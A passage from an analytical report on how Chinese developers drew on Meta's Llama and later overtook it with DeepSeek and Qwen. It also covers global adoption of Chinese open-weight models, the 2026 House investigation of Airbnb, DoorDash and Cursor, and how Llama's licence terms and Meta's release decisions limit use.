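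EleutherAI's argument refutes the claim that Yi depended on Meta's secrets, but Meta still deserves credit for a smaller contribution. It had shown that this combination of known parts trains reliably at up to 70 billion parameters, and its release had led thousands of programmers to write tools for that combination. 01.AI itself thanked the Llama community for reducing the work of building a model from scratch.

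### DeepSeek's own architecture

DeepSeek departed from Llama's design with its V2 model in May 2024. Two months later, an interviewer told Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder, that most Chinese companies copied Llama's architecture. In ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of the interview, Liang said this was reasonable for a company that wants to launch applications quickly. He wanted to build more capable models with limited resources, and he estimated that Llama's structure was two generations behind the world's best in training efficiency and running cost. He also said that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money. The bans gave him a strong reason to look for a more efficient design.

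One of DeepSeek's changes saves memory. As a model reads a text, it stores numbers called keys and values for every token, so that later tokens can refer back to it. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses each token's internal representation h into a short vector c and stores that instead:

c = W₁h

The model then works out the keys k and the values v from c with two further matrices:

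k = W₂c and v = W₃c

It also stores one more short vector that carries the token's position. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V2's successor, in which these two vectors total 576 numbers per token in each of 61 layers, or about 35,000 in all. Llama 3.1 405B also saves memory by letting groups of attention heads share keys and values, but it stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 126 layers, or about 258,000 in all. A server that needs less memory per token can handle more users at once. DeepSeek priced V2 at one yuan per million tokens, about a seventh of the cost of Llama 3 70B according to the introduction to Liang's interview.

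DeepSeek also replaced Llama's single large feed-forward block with many small experts. Each layer of V2 sends each token to a few of its 160 experts, and two additional experts process every token. Such a model can waste capacity if it keeps using the same experts, so V3 ranks them by s + b, where s measures how well an expert suits the token and b is a correction. After every training step, the system lowers b for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few.

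DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.788 million chip-hours and put the cost at $5.576 million, not counting earlier research and trial runs. V3 took less than a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, and it outperformed every other open model in DeepSeek's tests.

For each model, the table shows what the developer took from Llama and how much training it added. The estimate for Chinese-LLaMA uses a factor of 4 instead of 6 because LoRA does not calculate corrections for the fixed weights. V2 uses 21 billion parameters per token.

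| Model | Taken from Llama | Developer's own training text | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-13B | Weights and design | about 20 billion tokens | 1 × 10^21 |
| Baichuan 2-13B | Much of the design | 2.6 trillion | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| Qwen-14B | Most of the design | 3.0 trillion | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Yi-34B | Most of the design, some code | 3.1 trillion | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek 67B | Most of the design | 2 trillion | 8.0 × 10^23 |
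| DeepSeek-V2 | Only features common to most models | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Only features common to most models | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |

Alibaba stayed closer to the familiar structure and put its effort into training. Qwen3-Max, a closed Alibaba model from 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens using 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. That is twelve times the text and sixty times the compute used for the first Qwen.

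### Chinese laboratories building on one another

By 2025, Chinese developers could usually borrow from other Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a design like DeepSeek-V3's, Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE very probably began as Alibaba's Qwen, and most of the R1 distilled models also started from Qwen. In Türkoğlu's counts, the largest sources of borrowed code after Llama are DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-MoE, ahead of the French company Mistral.

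According to the encyclopedia entry *Yi (01.AI)* on systems-analysis.ru, 01.AI stopped pretraining its own language models in March 2025 and now sells products built mainly on DeepSeek's. If that is right, the firm that newspapers had accused of depending on Meta came to depend on another Chinese company two years after its founding.

Judging from individual cases, this change happened between the middle of 2023, when Baichuan and Alibaba had usable models, and the end of 2024, when DeepSeek had a better open model than Meta. A monthly count of Chinese-made derivatives by base model would show the timing and speed directly, but the published figures do not allow one. The counts that Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce sort derivatives only by where the base model came from, so a version of Qwen made in Seoul is counted the same way as one made in Shenzhen.

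### The Wynn-Williams claim

On 9 April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. Her prepared statement dealt mostly with censorship and user data, but in one sentence Wynn-Williams (2025) wrote that Llama "has contributed significantly to Chinese advances in AI technologies like DeepSeek". She offered no evidence for this in the statement. She had joined Facebook in 2011 and left after nearly seven years, about five years before Meta released Llama, so she could not have seen it happen from inside the company.

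Wynn-Williams (2025) went further in her written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, asserting that DeepSeek's model and Qwen 3 were both "built on" Llama and would not have been possible without it. Her only reference is an Amazon page about running the R1 distilled Llama models, which show DeepSeek improving Llama, not the reverse. According to the survey *LLMs4All* (2025), R1 has the same 671 billion parameters and expert design as V3. No Llama model has that structure. She gave no separate evidence for Qwen 3, and Zhang and Goldstein's comparison of weights counts against her claim.

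The names of the distilled models make this mistake easy, and it also appears in other official papers. A table in Luong's paper lists R1 as built on the "Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 base architectures", which is true only of the models distilled from R1.

Meta called Wynn-Williams's testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims", according to CBS News' *Meta whistleblower tells senators Facebook worked "hand in glove" with Chinese government*. The part of Meta's reply that CBS quoted was about its business in China and did not mention DeepSeek. CBS also quoted an earlier comment by a Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, who called "the alleged role of a single and outdated version" of Llama irrelevant because Chinese companies were releasing open models as fast as American ones, or faster. Stone wrote that in 2024 in response to a Reuters report about Chinese military researchers, not to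 Wynn-Williams's testimony, as The Hill's *Whistleblower tells senators that Meta undermined US security, interests* explains.

Stone had a point about the pace, since Alibaba and DeepSeek were both releasing strong models of their own by the autumn of 2024. But Llama had helped them in a limited way a year earlier. DeepSeek's first models followed Llama's design, and Chinese developers in general benefited from software written for it. The technical record does not support Wynn-Williams's broader claim that DeepSeek's and Alibaba's later models are based on Llama or could not have existed without it.

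### What Chinese developers would have lost

If Meta had published its papers but never released the weights, universities, hobbyists and small companies would have lost the most in 2023, because they could not pretrain their own models. They had other models to start from. MPT-7B, from the American company MosaicML, scored 27.2 percent on C-Eval in Baichuan's tests, within a tenth of a point of Llama 7B, though it was clearly worse in English. ChatGLM-6B, from Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu, was available from March 2023, and Baichuan and the Shanghai laboratory released theirs that summer. Not having Llama's weights would probably have delayed these users by three to five months.

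Companies that did their own pretraining would have lost less without Llama. Public papers described each part of its design, and mistakes in combining the parts would not necessarily have done much harm. Baichuan, for instance, tried two ways of marking word positions and found no significant difference in performance. The shared software would have been harder to replace, because programmers would have had to settle on another common structure, and Chinese companies would have written more of their own tools in the meantime. One to three months is a reasonable guess for the total delay. It could be longer if Llama's success persuaded these companies and their investors to train open models in the first place, but the companies' technical reports don't show whether it did.

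If Meta had withheld the Llama 3 weights in April 2024, Chinese developers would have had DeepSeek-V2 a month later and Alibaba's Qwen2, which included a 72-billion-parameter version, in June. Developers waiting for a strong base model would have lost two months at most. DeepSeek would have had to build its R1 distilled models on Qwen alone, which would have made little difference. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July, was harder to replace because no other open model was as capable at the time, and developers could use its outputs to train smaller models. DeepSeek-V3 filled that gap in December. For a large laboratory, Meta's technical paper may have been more useful than the weights, since it explained how to keep 16,000 chips working together for weeks. This scenario assumes that Meta would still have published the paper.

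By 2026, Chinese companies had little to lose from being cut off from Llama. Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce a December 2025 ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers, in which 23 of the 25 highest-rated open models were Chinese. The other two came from Mistral and OpenAI, and none was a Llama model. A Chinese company that still had a product running on Llama in 2026 could keep using its copy or spend a few weeks moving to a better Chinese model.

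## How much the rest of the world now builds on Chinese models

By 2026, developers outside China were building on Chinese models on a larger scale than Llama ever reached inside China. Most of them chose Alibaba's Qwen. It leads recent counts of downloads and derivatives, though the size of its lead varies between counts, sometimes by a factor of two. None of these counts includes what companies do with models on their own servers.

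### Derivatives on Hugging Face

Luong reported in March 2026 that Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face at the end of 2025, more than Llama or any other Western family. For the most popular models, Luong's counts include fine-tunes, small trained add-ons such as LoRA, merges of several models, and compressed copies. Compressing a model involves no new training, so a compressed copy is weak evidence that anyone has built on Qwen.

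The platform's own totals have risen since then. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 in March. Its August report, which Constellation Research quotes, put the total at 151,448, 4.7 times Llama's, and growing by 180 to 210 a day. By the end of November the total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the platform's latest survey. At 200 a day, the total would have grown by about 24,000 in those four months, so the pace seems to have held.

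Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen models, Fortune (2026) reported in August. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000, or over 200,000 when it included every model that mentions Qwen in its tags. A looser definition could therefore explain most of the difference.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a stricter definition. It tracks about 1,500 leading language models and identifies derivatives by the base model named in the uploader's label. It excludes derivatives with five or fewer lifetime downloads and copies that were only converted to run on a laptop. By this measure, Qwen was the base for 69 percent of new derivatives in February 2026 and Llama for 11 percent. Alibaba's release of Qwen3.5 that month may have helped, but Qwen's share had been at least 40 percent since May 2025.

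All Chinese models accounted for 70 percent of new derivatives that February. Nearly all of the Chinese lead in derivatives therefore comes from Alibaba's models, and if Alibaba stopped releasing them, it would affect the developers making these derivatives far more than if DeepSeek or Moonshot stopped.

The count misses derivatives whose makers leave the base-model label blank and versions that companies keep private. Spam can also inflate it. Lambert and Brand attribute most of a jump in Qwen derivatives in June 2024 to spam that got past their filter. Many uploads also have hardly any users. Of all models on Hugging Face, 85.6 percent have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total, according to Tencent's news service 腾讯科技 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

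### Downloads

Lambert and Brand count 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese language models from November 2023 to March 2026, against 723 million for American ones. A download here is any request for a model's files, by a person or a program. Software companies run automatic tests whenever a programmer changes code, and a test that fetches a small model can add thousands of downloads without adding any users. Coding agents also add to the traffic, and Hugging Face has recorded tens of millions of requests from them.

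Download counts may understate use as much as they overstate it. A company can download a model once, copy it to a thousand servers and serve millions of customers, but this counts as one download. Cloud providers keep their own copies, and many Chinese users download from ModelScope, a separate site.

Repeated automatic downloads mostly involve small models, which are Qwen's strength. 腾讯科技 reports that, among downloads for which the model's size is known, 83 percent went to models with fewer than a billion parameters and 1 percent to models with more than 100 billion. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models together had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than the combined total for all the models that Lambert and Brand track from Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI. Qwen's large download total is therefore weak evidence of which models power demanding products.

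Download totals also depend on what is counted. From January to July 2026, Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models, 418 million of Google's and 227 million of Meta's, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*. That is more than twice Lambert and Brand's total for Qwen over the whole period to March, probably in part because they exclude models that don't generate text. Alibaba reports 3 billion downloads. Fortune describes this as a six-month total, while China's trade-promotion council, CCPIT, describes it in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) as a cumulative total across all platforms.

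Estimates of China's share vary even more. The lowest comes from a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face, which covers downloads of new models over about a year. The Financial Times reported the study, and VC Cafe's *Why Open Source AI From China Is Eating Silicon Valley’s Lunch* (2025) quotes it. A table in The Decoder covers downloads during 2025 of models in their first year.

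| Count | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and Hugging Face, quoted by VC Cafe | about a year, published by November 2025 | 17% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face | about a year, published March 2026 | 41% | not stated |
| The Decoder | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Lambert and Brand, leading language models only | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

Some of the difference between the counts probably comes from how they treat copies uploaded by private individuals. If somebody in Lyon compresses a Qwen model and uploads it, a researcher can credit the downloads to China, to France or to no country. Hugging Face attributes about half of all-time downloads to individuals and groups without a clear home country, whereas users make up only 13.9 percent in The Decoder's table. All the counts that give both figures put China ahead, but a figure such as "41 percent of downloads"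 should be given with its definition.

Tokens, the units of text that models process, are a better measure of actual use. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to models from many companies, counts them. Among the ten most-used open models each month, Lambert and Brand found that the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8 percent to more than 70 percent in the 14 months to January 2026. In one week of August 2026, Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion tokens and American ones 9.17 trillion, according to *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of the whole market, because it attracts developers who shop around on price, and large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

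### Where the 80 percent figure came from

A popular claim is that 80 percent of American startups use Chinese models. Luong repeats a version of it, calling it a rough estimate by a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm. The partner, Martin Casado, told The Economist in August 2025 that among entrepreneurs who pitch to his firm, there was "an 80% chance they're using a Chinese open-source model".

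Casado later explained that his 80 percent figure covered only startups that use open models, which were 20 to 30 percent of new applicants, according to ciw.news' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*. By that estimate, 16 to 24 percent of applicants used Chinese models. The 80 percent figure was one investor's impression of the companies that approached one firm, but Luong applies it to all American startups.

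The corrected number is still substantial, given that hardly any American company had used Chinese models two years earlier. It is also more than a year old, and the models have improved since. But they don't suit everyone. In WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, Jon Gordner, who runs the startup Comment.io, said a cheaper model wasn't worth it if his team had to spend weeks fixing its mistakes. He expected to look at Chinese models once American companies stopped subsidising their subscriptions.

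### The House investigation

Better evidence about individual companies comes from Congress. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that his company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China cited the remark when they opened an investigation in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). They wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and extended the inquiry to DoorDash in July. The committees published their joint report on 20 November 2026.

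Its first finding is that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 customer-support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so a search for payments to China would not reveal their use of these models.

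Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, built the main model it sells under its own name, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base. Until then, customers were using a derivative of a Chinese model without knowing it, and a count of labelled derivatives would not have included Composer 2.

DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in what it called a "non-trivial" way, meaning at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs per family, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). All 25 could meet that threshold with total spending of $125,000, a very small sum for a company of DoorDash's size. The count shows that its engineers try many Chinese models, but not that the business depends on them.

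The committees describe the three companies as illustrative, and they chose at least one because it was already known to use Qwen. The report therefore shows that a large American company can run an important service on a Chinese model, but not how many do. For the wider economy, the committees cite a 41 percent share of downloads, the same number Hugging Face published in March.

The committees' second finding is that companies choose Chinese models for their price, freedom to customise and performance close to the best available. The committees say that the United States lacks a comparable open-weight model. The chairmen had already conceded the attractions of Chinese models in their July letter to DoorDash (House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026)).

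The price difference can be large. 凤凰网科技 reports that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Zhipu, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in one test of web-page design. GLM-5.2's list price is $4.40 per million output tokens, against $50 for Claude Fable 5. The same survey found that leading open models reach the scores of the best closed ones two to five months later. That lag matters little to a company that uses a model to summarise support calls. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, found larger American businesses warming to Chinese models for much the same reasons the committees give.

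### American open-weight models

Several American companies still publish weights. Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 for customers who want to adapt it heavily, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Inkling has 952 billion parameters, and Nvidia's largest model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, has 561 billion. The start-up Arcee publishes Trinity Large, OpenAI publishes gpt-oss-120b, and Google publishes its smaller Gemma models.

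No American open-weight model matches the best Chinese releases. In the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, the best American one came tenth, behind six Chinese models (Bot Mutiny). Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, ranked third on the Vals Index in August, behind two of Anthropic's closed Claude models, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Rankings don't measure how much worse the American model would do on a particular job, and for many routine jobs the difference may be very small.

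In each of the first seven months of 2026, the largest Chinese open model released had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In most of those months, the largest American one had fewer than 130 billion, as 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026) reports from Hugging Face's data. Larger models aren't always better, and small ones get most of the downloads, but companies that want an open model for long programming tasks usually want a large one.

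Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations published in those seven months were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones, according to 腾讯科技. Nvidia and the rival chipmaker AMD each uploaded more than 200 models, many of them prepared to run well on the company's own chips. AMD published no original base model above 100 billion parameters. So a customer who picks a large model from an American company's page may get Chinese weights.

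Download figures suggest that users would adopt a good American model if one were available. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with a target for its size and age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 fell well short of theirs. Zhipu's later GLM-5.3 reached 3.4 times its target after a week (Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*).

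Lambert and Brand also note that China's lead in quality is smaller than its lead in adoption. They explain that users tend to pick whichever open model is best, so a small advantage brings in most of the new projects. If that is right, an American model slightly better than Qwen at the popular sizes could win many of those projects back within a year or so.

### Third countries

Governments that want an AI model in their own language usually start from an open base model. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national projects built wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. The latest dates from February 2025. According to the newsletter, many projects will probably need a new base if Meta keeps its best models closed.

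Southeast Asia's leading regional models have used both American and Chinese bases. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, considers this a deliberate hedge. The paper also describes a less successful attempt at independence. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system consisting of DeepSeek's model running on Huawei's chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Malaysia could have run the same weights on other chips, so the chips tied the plan more closely to a foreign supplier than the model did.

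Some countries are trying to avoid the choice by building their own models. South Korea has named five companies, including LG and Naver, to build competitive domestic models, and in February 2026 three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at the same time (Hugging Face). IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, published a 375-billion-parameter model under a permissive licence in September 2026. According to Interconnects, it scores 37.8 on an index that combines many tests, while GLM-5.3, released the same day, scores 48.6. A country with enough money can thus have its own open model if it accepts clearly lower quality.

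CFG, a think tank in Brussels, warns that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese open-weight models uncritically. The warning is fair for new models but less convincing for those Europeans have already downloaded.

### The case that dependence is deliberate

In their fourth finding, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee say that Beijing deliberately uses open-weight releases, supported by state money, to make other countries dependent, and that Chinese companies have begun to charge for what they used to give away. The committees cite an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who recommended combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Leading Chinese developers lose a great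 deal of money, and state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help keep them in business.

The chairmen compare this with Huawei's telephone equipment. Small American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid to remove it. According to Sharma, the cost of removal rose from $1.9 billion to $4.98 billion, and the work was still unfinished six years later.

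The quotations are good evidence that some Chinese officials and scholars want other countries to depend on Chinese models, but weaker evidence about why companies release their weights. Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to attract customers to its cloud business, and Moonshot's income from paid access to its models has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3. In a Stanford HAI brief, Meinhardt and colleagues found a wide range of organisations behind China's open models and doubted whether their business plans would last.

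A shortage of chips is another reason Chinese developers release open weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power, according to the Jamestown Foundation. A company that can't serve the whole world from its own data centres loses less by letting others run its model. Luong leaves open whether China chose this approach or was forced into it. If a government later tried to use other countries' reliance on these models as leverage, the original motive would matter less than whether users could switch.

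### How easily users could leave

DoorDash's answers to the congressional committees are the most useful evidence on how quickly a company could stop using Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model, which is part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. This is plausible because the company could reuse its own data with a different base model and would have no physical equipment to replace, though it had an obvious interest in telling Congress that it could cope.

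Airbnb would not have to replace its model quickly if Beijing forbade all further releases, because its assistant would still answer 80,000 messages the next day. Huawei's equipment, by contrast, depends on the company for repairs, spare parts and software updates.

Developers have also abandoned a dominant open model before. Llama was the base for 44 percent of new derivatives in August 2024 but only 11 percent eighteen months later, according to Lambert and Brand. Developers switched once Qwen was better, despite the software, expertise and goodwill that had built up around Meta's models.

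That episode is a limited guide, because the people who left Llama were moving to a better model, while anyone who had to leave the most capable Chinese models today would be moving to a worse one. They would also be moving because the supply had stopped, perhaps at the same time as thousands of others, although heavy demand doesn't use up open weights.

Sharma considers the dependence shallow for now, and argues that it lies in users' need for "the next release they don't have". She expects it to deepen if the tools, trained engineers and hardware around Chinese models accumulate faster than users can switch away. There are early signs of such an effort. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format it had designed for future Chinese chips, and chips from eight Chinese companies could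 run its latest model on the day it was released in spring 2026. But moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days, so the models don't yet tie anyone to Chinese hardware.

### Licences and built-in behaviour

A supplier can also restrict users through a model's licence. 钛媒体 reports that more than 80 percent of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive licences. Users who have downloaded one of these models can generally keep using it on the same terms. The newest large models have stricter terms. Kimi K3's licence, for example, requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. This gives Moonshot legal leverage over an American cloud company that sells access to the model, but very little over a company that runs K3 for its own staff.

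The model's behaviour also came from its developer. Chinese models may avoid or slant political topics to comply with domestic rules, and the House report cites researchers who found that some wrote less secure code when a request mentioned a politically sensitive subject. Models built on them can inherit these behaviours. A company that knows its base model can test for them and train some of them away, but before the discovery Cursor's customers did not know there was a Chinese model to test.

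A bias in a Chinese model is a form of influence, and possibly a security problem, but it doesn't work like a threat to cut off supply. Beijing could change the next model, but it can't remove the bias from a copy already on someone else's server in return for a concession, or make it worse as a punishment.

China's models can also give it influence without any threat. Chatham House argues that China's proposals for governing AI, including the international organisation it launched in Shanghai in July 2026, would get little attention without models that other countries want. Zhang, a Chinese researcher quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, calls this "using technology to carry rules". Popular models can make a foreign ministry more willing to attend Beijing's meetings, but it is unclear whether they change its vote. Malaysia's retreat suggests that Washington can have more influence than the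 models do.

### Who is exposed

The users with the most to lose are those who need a new open model close to the frontier every few months. Anysphere, which sells Cursor in competition with OpenAI and Anthropic, is the clearest example. It would lose customers if its coding model did not improve for a year. It could move to Inkling or Nemotron, pay a rival for access to a closed model, or spend much more on training its own base model. A government that has promised its citizens an up-to-date national model would have similar options but less money.

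Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Such restrictions would also hurt Alibaba and Moonshot, which use free weights to find paying customers, and would send their foreign users to American developers.

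## Licence terms and decisions to stop releasing

A developer can limit who uses its models without any government order. It can publish the weights under a licence that forbids certain uses or users, or it can withhold the weights of its next model. Meta has done both, and the Chinese company Moonshot now attaches commercial conditions to its open weights.

### Llama's licence

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) is a contract that takes effect when a person clicks "I Accept" or starts using the files. It gives users a free, worldwide right to run, copy, change and redistribute the model, and they own any modifications they make.

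The best-known condition in Meta's Llama licence, introduced with Llama 2, requires a company to ask Meta for a separate licence if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before that version's release. Meta can refuse. Fortune (2023) described the condition as a way to lock out rivals and mentioned ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

The threshold is poorly targeted as a restriction on China. ByteDance and Tencent have enough users to need Meta's permission, but they can also afford to train their own models. DeepSeek, 01.AI and every university laboratory were far below the threshold when Llama could still have helped them. Meta also counts users only at the release date, so a start-up that later grows past the threshold can keep using the version it has.

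The licence also requires products built on Llama to display the words "Built with Llama". If a developer uses Llama or its outputs to improve another model and distributes the result, that model's name must begin with "Llama". Nvidia followed this rule with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. DeepSeek put its own name first in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which on a plain reading breaks the rule.

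The naming rule replaced a stricter one. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 barred developers from using the models' outputs to train other models. Meta has allowed this practice, known as distillation, with attribution since it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. That release included Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta had published until then.

Meta also excludes some users by location. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) grants no rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people who live in the European Union or companies based there. Both published Llama 4 models are multimodal, so the exclusion covers the whole family. The same restriction applies to the multimodal models in Llama 3.2. For companies, the restriction depends on where they have their headquarters, so an American company can have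 its engineers in Paris build a product on Llama 4 and sell it across Europe, but a French company cannot.

The policy has no such exclusion for China. A start-up in Hangzhou has the same rights to Llama 4 as one in Chicago if it follows the use rules and American trade law.

Meta's use rules for Llama forbid many activities, including "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". They also forbid operating critical infrastructure, and Meta gives the example of an electric company using Llama to manage a city's grid.

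### ChatBIT

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a military intelligence chatbot they had built on a Llama model. They worked at three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The case became widely known on 1 November, when Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported it for Reuters.

The base model had 13 billion parameters, but accounts differ on which Llama it was. One published copy of Pomfret and Pang's article names Llama 2, while the copy in Pakistan Today has "an earlier Llama 13B". GZERO Media names Llama 2 but dates it to February 2023, when Meta announced the first Llama. The version affects how the researchers could have obtained the weights. Meta vetted applicants for the first Llama, so the researchers would have needed its approval or a leaked copy. They could have downloaded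 Llama 2 by accepting Meta's terms, which already included the ban on military use in the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*.

The researchers wanted a tool that would gather and process intelligence and give officers reliable information for operational decisions. They fine-tuned Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could converse and answer questions on military subjects. In their tests, ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, according to EM360Tech's *Chinese researchers used Meta Llama to develop AI model for military use* (2024). The researchers did not explain how they measured performance or say whether the army had put the system into service.

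The formula C = 6 × N × D shows how small the project was. Assume 1,000 tokens per record and three passes through the data:

D = 100,000 × 1,000 × 3 = 3 × 10^8 tokens

C = 6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP

A single H100 chip, running at the speed Meta got from its own, would finish in about 16 hours. Longer records would take more time, but a university department could still afford the computing.

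By June 2024 the researchers also had good substitutes in Baichuan 2-13B and Qwen-14B, which were about the same size as their Llama model and much better in Chinese. If Meta had somehow kept Llama from them, they would probably have lost a few days. So although ChatBIT is good evidence that PLA researchers used an American model, it does little to show that they needed one.

Meta replied that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. It also played down the importance of one outdated model.

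### Meta's exception for the United States

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters article, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to American government agencies and contractors for national security work. TechRadar reported that Meta's partners included Lockheed Martin, Oracle and Amazon's cloud business. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data.

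Meta could hardly have arranged these projects in three days, but it may well have brought the announcement forward in response to ChatBIT, as the timing suggests.

Meta's Llama 4 policy, published five months later, still forbids military use and makes no exception for the United States. In practice, Meta decides case by case which armed forces have permission to use Llama. In its FAQ, it invites government agencies and their partners to write in if the policy prohibits what they want to do, and promises to consider each request.

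### What a licence can enforce

Meta can enforce the ban only if it learns of a violation, and it acknowledges that it cannot see what people put into a downloaded model or what comes out. ChatBIT became known because its developers published a paper about it.

If Meta discovers a breach, it can terminate the licence, and the user must then delete the model. California courts hear disputes. A judge there could rule against the Academy of Military Science but could not inspect its computers in Beijing or make anyone there delete the model. Meta's case would be weaker against someone who had used a leaked copy and never clicked "I Accept". It would have to rely more on copyright, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights.

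The threat of legal action matters more to a company that sells to Americans, raises money in New York or rents servers from Amazon, because it has assets that a court can reach and customers who might question a breach. Large European businesses have legal departments that will read the multimodal exclusion and follow it. Llama's licence therefore restrains a carmaker in Stuttgart more than a military institute in Beijing, although American officials would want roughly the opposite.

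Even companies that courts can reach often ignore minor licence terms. In the newsletter article *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), Nathan Lambert observes that almost nobody complies with display requirements such as "Built with Llama".

### From Llama to Muse

Meta can withhold a model without anyone else's compliance. After releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, it went sixteen months without publishing the weights of another general-purpose language model.

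Meta's new AI chief, Alexandr Wang, still planned some open releases. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 6 April that Meta intended to offer open versions of its next models eventually, after checking them for new safety risks and keeping some parts proprietary. Meta released Muse Spark that month as a closed model. Selected partners could try it through an API, and Meta said only that it might open future versions, according to Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset*.

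Meta resumed open releases in August with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. Five days earlier it had launched the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model, and it now promised to publish that model's weights too (Patience, *Meta Reopens Its Models*, 2026). When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would release the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

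| Model | Launch in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | Closed at launch |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Open, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | Closed at launch |
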